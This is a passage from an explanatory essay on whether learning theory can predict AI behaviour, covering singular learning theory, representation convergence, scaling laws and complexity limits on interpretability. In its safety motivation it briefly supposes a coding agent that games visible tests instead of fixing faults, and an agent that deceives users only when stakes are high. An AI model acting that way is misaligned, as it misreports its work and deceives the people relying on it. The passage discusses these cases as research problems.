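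An exact natural latent exists only when the observations share a feature that accounts for all of the dependence between them. If two coins land the same way 90 per cent of the time, neither coin reveals anything certain about the other, so no exact natural latent exists. Approximate natural latents are more common, and the theorem allows for small errors. For example, two batches of 1,000 flips of the same bent coin each reveal its bias to within a few percentage points, and the bias explains nearly all of what the batches have in common.

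This result is unusually general for a claim about concepts, because it would apply even to an AI with a completely new architecture. But it requires the two models to agree in their predictions, and a superhuman AI would presumably predict some things much better than people do. It also requires the AI's variables to mediate between the observations, and a system could predict well without any internal variable that does this, just as the huge table of actions contained no probabilities. Finally, many human concepts that matter for safety, such as honesty, may not be natural latents over anything people know how to specify.

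### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Other researchers look for shared concepts by comparing trained networks. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that different networks represent data in increasingly similar ways and are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) sets out a version of this hypothesis in which pictures, text and other data all come from one underlying space, and learning reverses the processes that produced them.

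Huh and colleagues report that larger vision and language models are more alike in which items they place close together. To measure this, we can give a vision model 1,000 pictures and a language model the matching captions, then list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If a picture of a harbour and its caption have three neighbours in common, the overlap for that item is 0.3. Unrelated models would have an average overlap of about 0.01.

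According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), better performance is linked to greater similarity only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap, and researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger et al., 2026) challenges the hypothesis on technical grounds and proposes an "Aristotelian" alternative. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), some of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, more of which are possible in larger networks. As an extreme example, if we test a layer of 1,000 neurons on only 500 items, a linear map can usually match its activations perfectly to any other representation of those items, even a random one. Comparisons therefore need a baseline of shuffled items, and similarity should count only if it exceeds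 that baseline.

Nayebi's theorems offer a possible reason for convergence. If two agents have almost no regret on the same bets and their memories contain only the distinctions those bets require, the memories must group histories in the same way, up to relabelling. But trained networks often store far more than their tasks require. The theorems also don't constrain how close the groups are to each other, which is what the Platonic hypothesis is about, so they would hold even if each group had completely different nearest neighbours in the two agents. Similar training data could also produce much of the agreement between current models.

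*The Concept of Representation in ML* adds the philosophical objection that even real agreement between two models wouldn't establish what their representations refer to. If both models place dogs and foxes seen at dusk in the same region, that region might represent dogs, with the foxes placed there by mistake, or it might represent dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk, with no mistakes. Similarity scores are the same in both cases. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses a representation in a task. This would distinguish the two cases if, for instance, the system tried to correct itself after getting a better view of the fox.

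## What training implies about the resulting system

A system's scores leave much of its internal structure undetermined, but developers also know its training data, architecture and *learning rule* (the procedure that adjusts its parameters), because they chose them. A theory of learning would use these choices to predict which of many possible solutions training finds, and therefore how the system will behave on inputs that were not in its training data.

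*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) compares current AI training to industrial chemistry. Engineers combine data, architecture and computing power to reach a target score, much as chemists combine reactants. Unlike chemists, they don't know the properties of their product in advance.

### Counting near-optimal parameters

Training tries to minimise a model's *loss*, its average error. Around any minimum there are other parameter settings whose loss is almost as low. The volume of these settings shrinks as we require their loss to be closer to the minimum, and it shrinks faster around some minima than others. *Singular learning theory*, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has spent over two decades developing, measures this rate.

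Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and its loss is w². The loss is within a tolerance ε of the minimum when w lies between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2√ε. If the loss is w⁴ instead, the length is 2ε^(1/4). Cutting the tolerance from 1 to 0.0001 shrinks the first range from 2 to 0.02, but the second only from 2 to 0.2. In general, apart from a logarithmic factor in some cases, the volume of near-optimal settings is

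V(ε) ≈ cε^λ,

where c is a constant and λ is the *local learning coefficient* of that minimum. It is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. Each time we halve the tolerance, we need λ more bits to specify a setting that meets it. A solution with a low coefficient therefore takes less information to pin down, and in this sense it is simpler.

For an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in d parameters, the local learning coefficient is d/2. Neural networks can have far lower coefficients because the loss rises more slowly than a square, or doesn't rise at all, in many directions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of the loss w₁²w₂⁴, which has two parameters but a coefficient of only 1/4. Parameter symmetries also lower the coefficient. A ReLU network with 41 parameters and 10 free scaling factors has a coefficient of at most 15.5, instead of 20.5.

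Lau and colleagues also prove that a smooth, reversible change of coordinates leaves the coefficient unchanged. This is useful for a map, because rescaling a neuron then does not move the network on it. But the coefficient depends on the data, so the same parameters can have different coefficients for two kinds of text.

### A choice between two solutions

The coefficient affects which solution an ideal statistical learner prefers. A *Bayesian* learner gives every parameter setting an initial probability, then raises or lowers it according to how well that setting predicts the training examples. After n examples, the learner can hardly distinguish settings whose losses differ by less than about 1/n. Around a given minimum, these settings occupy a volume of roughly n^(−λ). Multiplying this volume by e^(−nL), the penalty for error, gives the region's share of the probability, up to a constant.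 The negative logarithm of that share is the *free energy*,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the minimum and the logarithm is natural. The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy.

Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.10 and a coefficient of 20, while solution B has a loss of 0.11 and a coefficient of 5.

| Training examples | Free energy of A | Free energy of B | Favoured solution |
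|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 238.2 | 144.5 | B |
| 14,400 | 1,631.5 | 1,631.9 | Nearly tied |
| 100,000 | 10,230.3 | 11,057.6 | A |

A is more accurate, but B has the higher odds until the learner has seen about 14,400 examples, where 0.01n = 15 log n. The switch is abrupt, because the next thousand examples multiply the odds in favour of A by about 8,000. The formula leaves out smaller terms that could move the crossing point somewhat.

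Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues see a safety problem in this. Suppose developers want behaviour A, and B is a simpler substitute. For example, a coding agent might learn to make the visible tests pass rather than to fix the underlying fault. A learner with too few examples will learn B even if the training data favour A.

Most networks learn by *stochastic gradient descent*, which makes small corrections based on a few examples at a time, rather than by Bayesian inference. The safety argument depends on this process finding the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour, and on further training working like more data. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, call the match between the two kinds of learning a hypothesis with some evidence, not a theorem.

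*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) gives one reason the match might hold. It shows that when random noise is added to gradient descent, the noise pulls the parameters towards regions with more free directions, and the pull becomes extremely strong near those regions. But the proof requires smooth functions, and ReLU has a corner at zero, so networks that use it would need a separate theory.

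### Estimating the coefficient

Nobody can calculate the coefficient of a large network exactly. Lau and colleagues estimate it by starting at the trained parameters and taking many noisy training steps, while an extra force pulls the parameters back towards the start. Then they compute

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start).

With 10,000 examples, n / log n is about 1,086, so an average rise in loss of 0.012 gives an estimate of 13. The formula agrees with the definition in simple cases. If we ignore the extra force, the average rise is (log n)/(2n) for the loss w², which gives an estimate of 1/2, and (log n)/(4n) for w⁴, which gives 1/4.

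The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks have no nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between their layers, and mathematicians know their exact coefficients. Lau and colleagues also trained ResNet18, an image model, on a standard set of small images. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all produced lower coefficients and better accuracy on new images. Most of the training losses had fallen to zero, so the coefficient showed differences between the models that the loss did not. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, reports that the coefficient also distinguishes models trained under different settings but with similar losses.

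The estimate is sensitive to how researchers set up the walk. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) explains that with too little noise, the walk explores slowly and the results scatter, while with too much, it can move into a neighbouring solution. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports an estimate of 116.7 ± 2.2 for one small network after calibration, but 157 ± 57 with settings carried over from another network. For a single inactive neuron, the method gave a negative estimate, although a true coefficient cannot be negative.

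Researchers can calibrate the walk on models with known learning coefficients, but *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees that the walk converges. A map that used the coefficient as an axis would need a separate calibration for each kind of network. Otherwise, differences between the walks could look like differences between the systems.

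### Timaeus's experiments on training

Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, uses singular learning theory to study how networks develop. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, some of whom work there, describe experiments in which small transformers learned language in stages. The models first learned *bigrams*, or which token tends to follow which, and then longer sequences. Later they learned to match nested brackets and acquired *induction*, the ability to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict the word that followed it. After one mention of "Mrs Dalloway", a model with induction predicts "Dalloway" the next time "Mrs" appears. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses the local learning coefficient to track how models that sort lists develop.

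This order fits the free-energy formula, which predicts simple solutions early in training and complex ones later. But it is weak evidence for the formula, because other theories predict the same order. For example, mathematicians have worked out exactly how some deep linear networks train, without using the coefficient, and found that they learn the strongest patterns in the data first.

*Patterning* contains a more demanding test. Wang and Murfet wanted to work backwards from a desired internal structure to the training data that would produce it. Their main tool is the *susceptibility*, which measures how much a feature of the network's structure would respond to a small change in the data mix. They estimate it from random walks like the one used for the coefficient, by checking whether the loss on a given piece of text rises and falls with the slack in a given part of the network.

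If dh is a small change in the data mix and χ is the table of susceptibilities, the structure changes by dμ = χ dh. Inverting this equation gives the smallest change in the data that should have the desired effect. Suppose one feature responds by 3 for each unit of extra code and by 4 for each unit of extra dialogue. To raise it by 1, we would add 0.12 units of code and 0.16 of dialogue, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

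Wang and Murfet applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters. Giving more weight to the tokens the calculation picked out made the induction circuit form sooner, and giving them less weight delayed or prevented it.

In a second experiment, transformers learned to classify strings of brackets. One possible rule accepts a string if its brackets nest properly, and another accepts it if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Both accept "(())" and reject "(((", but only the second accepts "))((". The two rules gave the same answer for every string in the original training data, so a model could score perfectly with either. The calculation singled out strings that almost satisfied one of the rules. Retraining on suitably modified data changed the proportion of models that learned each rule.

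Here the theory predicted how a change in data would affect models that nobody had trained yet, which is stronger evidence than a description of existing models. The evidence also concerns which of two rules a model follows when both fit its training, a property that taxonomies and test scores miss. However, the models were tiny, and the researchers knew both candidate rules beforehand. Someone trying to make a large model honest would first have to find out what the dishonest alternatives look like inside it.

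### Whether alignment needs a theory of data

Timaeus wants such a theory because developers try to align AI with human intentions through training. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland (2025) observes that they use the same few methods to give models abilities and values, and change only the data. Predicting the next token of web pages teaches a model facts and language, while predicting the next token of model answers teaches it to be helpful. Reinforcement learning from a program that grades mathematics answers improves the model's reasoning, and reinforcement learning from human preferences makes it more polite.

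Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues conclude that alignment requires understanding how data shape a model's structure and how that structure determines its behaviour in new situations. They argue that testing can't replace this understanding because models with the same test results may generalise differently. They consider the objections that such an understanding may be unnecessary or out of reach. They reply to the first that people shouldn't expect to manage a powerful and dangerous technology safely with only a shallow, empirical grasp of how it develops.

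The argument shows that test results alone are not enough, but it doesn't show that a theory of data is the only solution. Developers could also examine the finished model or restrict what it can do. In reinforcement learning, the model produces many of its own training examples, so a theory of data would have to describe how the model affects the data as well as how the data affect the model.

### Vaintrob's objections

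In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob accepts Watanabe's theorems but doubts that real networks are in the regime where the theorems hold. His objections concern Bayesian learning itself, so they would apply even if gradient descent matched it perfectly.

The free-energy formula becomes exact as the number of examples grows while the number of parameters stays fixed. In a network with billions of parameters, the formula's errors could be enormous with any realistic amount of data. In the worst case, the number of examples needed to guarantee that the formula is accurate grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters.

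The formula also requires the flat directions to be exactly flat. Consider the loss w⁴ + 0.0001w². The first term dominates when w is well above 0.01, and the volume shrinks with exponent 1/4, but the second term dominates when w is well below 0.01, and the exponent is 1/2. The true coefficient is therefore 1/2, but detecting this would take on the order of a hundred million examples. Almost any imperfection in the architecture or the data adds a small term like this. Symmetries built into the architecture still produce exactly flat directions, but Vaintrob thinks their contribution is small compared with the effects researchers measure.

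He gives two cases in which he thinks the theory fails. One is *modular addition*, the arithmetic of a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour dial. Mean-field theory, a method from physics, predicts the free energy of networks that learn this task, and experiments confirm its predictions. To a first approximation, each neuron draws its weights at random from the same distribution, and the free energy depends on that distribution rather than on the shape of any single minimum. The resulting number need not be a fraction, as a learning coefficient must be.

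The other case is splitting a table of weights into the product of two smaller tables. The formula applies if every pattern in the original table is either strong or has exactly zero strength. In real networks, the strength of the i-th pattern falls off roughly as i^(−α), with α between about 0.3 and 0.5. At α = 0.5, the hundredth pattern is a tenth as strong as the first and the ten-thousandth is a hundredth as strong, so no clear gap separates strong patterns from weak ones. Vaintrob reports that the theory's prediction is then wrong both in its size and in how it changes with the number of examples.

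Hoogland partly answers this in his description of the programme. He calls Bayesian learning an idealisation that leaves a gap, and says researchers have to check its predictions on networks trained in the ordinary way. The successful experiments also don't depend on the infinite limit. In the example above, a walk at a realistic noise level would give an estimate near 1/4, which correctly describes how the learner behaves with the data it has, even though the true coefficient is 1/2.

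Vaintrob would largely agree, since he praises Timaeus's experiments and co-wrote a paper in which the estimate tracked the complexity of what networks learned in modular addition. He wants researchers to describe such results in terms borrowed from physics, such as heat capacity, instead of treating them as confirmation of a theory about singularities. This seems the safer reading. The estimated coefficient has been an informative measurement in small networks, but further experiments have to justify using it on large ones, because the theorems don't guarantee that it will be informative there.

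### Learning mechanics

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, see singular learning theory as one of several routes to the same goal. They call the theory they expect *learning mechanics*, by analogy with the branches of physics that describe how forces move objects. They think it is emerging from five strands of research:

- *Solvable cases*. In simplified networks, such as deep linear ones, mathematicians can calculate the whole course of training.
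- *Limits*. Networks become easier to analyse when the number of neurons in a layer goes to infinity, much as the gas laws assume infinitely many particles.
- *Empirical laws*. For example, when each step uses all the data and has learning rate η, the sharpest curvature of the loss usually climbs to about 2/η and stays there.
- *Theories of hyperparameters*, the settings that engineers choose before training and mostly find by trial and error.
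- *Universal behaviour*. Image generators with different architectures, for instance, can turn the same random noise into nearly identical pictures.

Simon and colleagues emphasise accurate predictions of average behaviour more than worst-case guarantees. One of their best examples concerns the *learning rate*, which controls how far each step moves the parameters. Engineers have to try several values, and each trial on a very large model is expensive. With the usual set-up, the best value falls as the network gets wider, so they can't simply reuse the value that worked for a narrow network.

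To see why width matters, suppose an output adds up contributions from 10,000 neurons. Before training, the contributions are random and mostly cancel, so their sum is typically about √10,000 = 100 times the size of one contribution. Dividing the sum by 100 keeps the output about the size of one contribution. But training changes the contributions in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. Each contribution therefore has to change by only 0.01 to move the output by 1. The wider the network, the less each neuron changes, and in an infinitely wide network the neurons learn no new features.

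If we divide by 10,000 instead, each neuron's contribution has to change by 1 to move the output by 1, so the neurons do learn, however wide the network is. A scheme called the *maximal update parameterisation* extends this reasoning to every layer and to the learning rate. In experiments with transformers that used this scheme, the best learning rate stayed almost constant across widths. Engineers can therefore find the best rate on a narrow network and use it on a wide one.

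This is a prediction about networks that nobody has trained. However, the mathematics describes infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it doesn't fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. The prediction is also about how to train a network, not what the network will do after training.

Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own. They compare it to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's goals and personality to psychology. Learning mechanics also focuses on averages, which limits its use in safety work. A theory could correctly predict that a model will give wrong answers 1 per cent of the time without identifying which answers will be wrong, and if an agent deceived its users only when the stakes were high, the deception would barely affect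 the average.

### Scaling laws and the acceleration of 2026

Scaling laws are the best-known empirical laws in the field. According to Simon and colleagues, the final loss follows a power law in computing power, data and network size, within one family of architectures. A simplified version is

L = aC^(−α),

where C is the computing power used in training and a and α are constants that researchers fit to past models. If α is 0.05, ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. No theory can yet reliably predict α from the data and the architecture in realistic settings.

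In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argues that AI developers should track perplexity as a shared measure of progress (Pachocki, 2026). He also gives the *log-perplexity* of OpenAI's models before post-training, which allows a rare outside check on a leading company's models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability a model gave to each token in a text. A lower value means the model predicts the text better. If the probabilities for three tokens are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the log-perplexity is (0.693 + 0.223 + 0.105)/3 = 0.34.

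*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 models since GPT-3.5. All 13 were measured on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity itself fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

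Extending the earlier line would have given a badly wrong prediction for 2026. Whether a scaling law would also have been wrong depends on how much computing power went into each model. Under the simplified law, if computing power grows by a constant factor each year, the loss falls by a constant percentage, so the yearly improvement shrinks slightly. To make the loss fall 7.1 times as fast with the same methods, OpenAI would have had to raise the old growth factor to roughly the power 7.1. If computing power had been doubling every year, it would have had to grow about 137-fold a year, which is hardly plausible. But if it had been growing by only 20 per cent a year, a 3.7-fold increase each year would have been enough.

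The published chart can't settle this, because its horizontal axis shows dates rather than training compute. Raschka would like to see a version that uses compute. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and a backlog of computing power within a few months. On this account, the slow years were the anomaly, and the fast period partly makes up for them. This fits the public information gw cites, but gw offers it only as the default explanation, to be replaced if someone finds a better one.

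Measurement problems could also contribute. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the sample of unseen code is small and that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks is possible but unlikely. The change in how text is split came with GPT-4o in 2024, so it alone would not explain a break in 2026.

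### From one set of methods to another

A scaling law fitted to one set of methods can predict how those methods perform with more computing power, and can give a baseline for judging new methods. To predict what the new methods will achieve, we need to know how they change the law's constants.

The easiest case is a new method that is k times as efficient at every scale. Its loss is a(kC)^(−α), so its curve is the old method's curve shifted sideways. One small experiment is enough to find k and predict the results of much larger training runs.

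In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) measured such shifts by combining openly published training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. At a fixed, fairly small amount of computing power, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, methods from 2025 needed about 1/44 of the computing power that a law fitted in 2019 would have predicted. Patel and Han had to compare the models by their scores on simple tests, because loss is not a fair comparison between models trained on different kinds of text. A law for loss is therefore harder to apply when the data changes, and better data has produced much of the progress.

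Small experiments can also mislead, because some methods help more at larger scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A design that activates only part of the network for each token might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary one in a small training run, but 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. Someone who tested it only at the small scale would probably discard it. The new design improves faster with scale, and a scaling law fitted to the ordinary design can't predict that difference. Researchers would need to train an architecture unlike any built so far at several scales before they could extrapolate its performance.

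Predicting a model's loss is also not enough to predict its capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pre-training and so doesn't affect this loss. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit based on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o3 as nearly the same system. Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it.

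## Limits on any general map

If a scaling law fails because developers have changed their methods, researchers can measure again. But some limits on maps are theorems, so new measurements won't remove them. Each theorem depends on premises, though, and may not apply to a map that doesn't satisfy all of them.

### Rice's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can correctly decide a non-trivial behavioural property for every program. A property is *behavioural* if any two programs that compute the same thing both have it or both lack it. It is *non-trivial* if some programs have it and others don't.

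No checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print "delete". If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program A ever stops. We would write a program B that runs A silently and prints "delete" when A finishes. B prints "delete" only if A stops, so checking B would tell us whether A stops, and Turing proved that no method can do this for every program. The same argument applies to "sends an email" or "hides a failed test", once someone has defined these as behaviour.

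The theorem rules out a map that covers all programs, always gives an answer, is never wrong, and places programs by a procedure that a computer can carry out. Giving up any one of these is enough to escape:

- A map can cover fewer programs. A neural network that runs once per input always stops after a fixed number of steps. If it has finitely many possible inputs, a computer could in principle try them all.
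- It can ask about a limited time. To find out whether a program prints "delete" in its first million steps, we can run it for a million steps.
- It can sometimes answer "don't know". A checker might approve every program that contains no print instruction and decline to judge the rest.

The first escape is less helpful for agents. A model that can write code, run it and store the results is again a general-purpose program, except that its memory is finite. Strictly speaking, Rice's theorem doesn't apply to systems with finite memory, but a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory has about 2 to the power of 128 billion possible states, too many for any procedure to check. For real systems, the obstacle is therefore the amount of computation required, not undecidability.

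### Legg's theorem

Legg's 2006 paper *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* concerns programs that predict the next bit of a sequence. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg gives predictors unlimited time, memory and data, and asks how simple a very capable one can be.

For every predictor, there is a sequence that it always gets wrong. We can build this sequence by writing down the opposite of the predictor's first prediction, then the opposite of its second, and so on. For example, a predictor that starts with 0 and then repeats the last bit will get every bit of 1, 0, 1, 0, ... wrong. A predictor that can detect this alternation will still get every bit of some other sequence wrong.

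The program that writes the bad sequence consists of the predictor plus a short instruction to reverse its answers, so the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity exceeds the predictor's by at most a constant. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n, its bad sequence must have complexity above n, so the predictor's complexity must be at least about n. Legg also shows that a predictor with complexity only slightly above n can learn all of these sequences.

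A second theorem limits what anyone can prove about such predictors. A program could list every possible proof in some system of mathematics until it finds a proof that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n, and then output that predictor. If n is a million, the program needs only about 20 bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code. But the predictor would have complexity of at least about a million, and a short program can't output something that complex. So, if the mathematics is consistent, no such proof exists. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of mathematics and reference machine, such proofs become impossible once n is around 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about the length of a sentence.

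The same paper provides the best reply, which is that the sequences that make prediction hard take an enormous amount of computation to produce. A single short predictor can learn any sequence whose nth bit some program produces in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. It runs all short programs for long enough and follows one that matches the sequence so far. Nobody is likely to need a sequence whose 100th bit takes more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps, so the theorem by itself excludes almost nothing of practical interest.

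However, that short predictor is far too slow to use, and the theorem has a version for fast predictors. If a predictor takes one second per bit, a program that outputs the opposite of each prediction also takes about one second per bit. A predictor must therefore still be complex if it learns every sequence, up to a given complexity, that takes about as long to produce as the predictor's own predictions. Legg concludes that at some point the development of very general predictors has to become mainly experimental.

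This is less of an obstacle to safety than to a universal theory of learning. The second theorem concerns proofs that a predictor learns *everything* up to some complexity. It doesn't prevent proofs about particular systems, such as the one about the car with a capped steering angle.

### Simple rules that learn complicated things

Legg's theorem applies to the finished predictor, whatever produced it. *Glass box learners want to be black box* (Wyeth, 2025) uses this to explain why large models are so hard to interpret. The algorithm that trains a transformer is fairly simple, but people mostly care about the trained model, which is very complex. The trained model's ability to learn from its input is what invites comparison with Solomonoff induction.

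A commenter on the post asks whether the source code of an intelligent machine should state that tyres are usually black. If the code contains all such facts, it will be as complicated as the world. If it doesn't, it must be a learning algorithm that discovers them. That algorithm might be simple and legible, but so was the one that produced GPT-3, and GPT-3 itself is not legible.

The learned content can be complex while the learning rule stays simple. Wyeth doubts that the simple rule makes the result safe, since a short program that learns and modifies itself might end up looking like noise, as any fully compressed description does. Wyeth still thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence could help people choose a safer objective for the system to optimise. Another commenter argues that understanding an algorithm can help people prevent particular failures, which is a more modest aim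 than making it safe overall.

Yet Legg's sense of complexity explains only part of what makes networks hard to read. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, gives an example in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026). In principle, the rules of some board games, the training algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce AlphaZero. AlphaZero's Kolmogorov complexity is therefore small compared with its list of parameters, but the short description doesn't make the parameters readable, and someone has to run the training to get the parameters from it.

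### The cost of answering questions about a model

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs by how much computation it takes to explain their decisions. The three are decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that branches can rejoin; perceptrons, which compare one weighted sum with a threshold; and multilayer perceptrons, which are neural networks with several layers.

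Suppose a perceptron approves a loan if 3a + 2b + 2c is at least 4, where a is 1 if the applicant has a job, b is 1 if they own a home and c is 1 if they have savings. An applicant with a job and a home but no savings scores 5. Losing the job would cut the score to 2, so one change would reverse the decision. The job and the home together guarantee approval with or without savings, but neither does alone, so the smallest sufficient reason for the approval has two parts. Of the eight possible applicants, four would get a loan. With 300 features, nobody could list all the possible applicants, and how hard it is to answer questions like these depends on the model and the question.

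| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Perceptron | Multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features reverse it? | Fast | Fast | NP-complete |
| Do some k or fewer features guarantee it? | NP-complete | Fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| With some features fixed, how many completions get a "yes"? | Fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an *NP-complete* problem, a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, but nobody knows a fast way to find one, and a fast method for one such problem would give fast methods for all of them. *#P-complete* problems involve counting solutions and are at least as hard. For *Σ₂ᵖ-complete* problems, even checking a proposed solution seems to be hard. For example, to check that ten features guarantee a network's decision, we would have to show that no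 combination of values for the other features reverses it.

Neither of the simpler models, perceptrons and decision diagrams, is easier to explain in every respect. We can find the fewest changes that reverse a perceptron's decision by starting with the features that affect the score most, but there is no known shortcut for counting exactly how many combinations of weights pass the threshold. Counting is easy with a decision diagram, because we can add up the results backwards from the ends of the branches, but the smallest sufficient reason for a decision is hard to find. This supports treating legibility as relative to a question.

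Multilayer perceptrons are never easier than the other two model types in the table. *Even-if Explanations* (2024) finds the same ordering for the question of how far an input can change without changing the decision.

Explaining a network's internal parts also takes a lot of computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove that many versions of the search for circuits in multilayer perceptrons are intractable, including some that accept approximate answers and some that limit features of the network or the circuit. Some less demanding searches are tractable, so researchers may do better to look for a useful circuit than for the smallest one.

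### Why a hard worst case may not matter

These proofs construct networks that are hard to explain. For any SAT problem, we can build a network that accepts exactly the inputs that satisfy all the problem's conditions. If the network rejects an input, then finding out whether any change to that input would make the network accept it also tells us whether the problem has a solution. A fast method for explaining every network would therefore solve SAT quickly.

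A proof of worst-case hardness shows that some networks are hard to explain, but not that training produces them. SAT solvers routinely handle large practical problems even though SAT is NP-complete, and trained networks might likewise have regularities that make them easier to explain than the worst case. Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) argue in *Hard to Explain* that the difficulty also depends on which inputs an explanation has to cover. A bank, for example, might not need explanations to cover applicants who couldn't exist, although describing which applicants could exist may itself be complicated. Worst-case hardness also doesn't rule out provable guarantees for particular networks, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues such guarantees for circuit discovery.

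Nothing guarantees that trained networks are easy to analyse. Developers select them for performance, and some tasks may require calculations that are hard to analyse. To find out whether a task requires such calculations, researchers have to study networks that do it.

In October 2026, AI systems refuted an assumption that computer scientists use to estimate how long these computations take. The *Exponential Time Hypothesis* held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, in which each condition has at most three parts, grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gave another a day later. An internal Claude model found the second refutation, which was formalised in the proof checker Lean. The term 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, as √n does.

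The refutations don't make explanations faster to compute in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the problem has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. The classifications in the table still hold because they don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Reading "NP-complete" as "slow" requires only the weaker assumption that P and NP differ, which is still unproved. But any claim that explaining a network takes exponential time has lost its support if it relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

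### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center hopes that a network's surprising behaviour always has an explanation that a computer can check. Its paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's suggestion that outrageous coincidences in mathematics happen for a reason. If 11 per cent of the digits of π were 3s, instead of the expected 10 per cent, Gowers would expect an explanation, though not necessarily a proof.

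ARC turned this into a precise conjecture about *reversible circuits*, which transform a string of 3n bits in such a way that different inputs always give different outputs. Call a circuit *special* if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that some fast verification program V has two features:

- For every special circuit, there is a reasonably short piece of advice that makes V accept the circuit.
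- For 99 per cent of random circuits, no advice makes V accept.

"Fast" and "reasonably short" both mean bounded by a fixed power of the circuit's size.

Suppose n is 20, so the circuit handles 60 bits. About 1.1 trillion inputs end in 20 zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random shuffle, each would have about a one in a million chance of giving an output that ends in 20 zeros, so we would expect about a million such outputs. The probability of getting none would be roughly 10 to the power of −455,000. But some circuits produce none for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and the advice could point this out.

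The 99 per cent is essential because if V had to reject every circuit that isn't special, the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP, which most experts, including ARC's researchers, think is false. ARC's V can accept some circuits that aren't special if they look as though they might be. For example, a circuit that leaves its first n bits alone and scrambles the rest has about a 37 per cent chance of being special, so V may accept it without settling whether it is.

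In the LessWrong discussion of *A computational no coincidence principle*, a critic argues that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. For example, an arbitrary program might stop after exactly 100 steps for no deeper reason. An ARC researcher replies that the principle concerns only coincidences too unlikely to expect by luck, given the number of cases. Ten bits can specify 1,024 cases, so an event with a 1 per cent chance should occur by luck in about ten of them.

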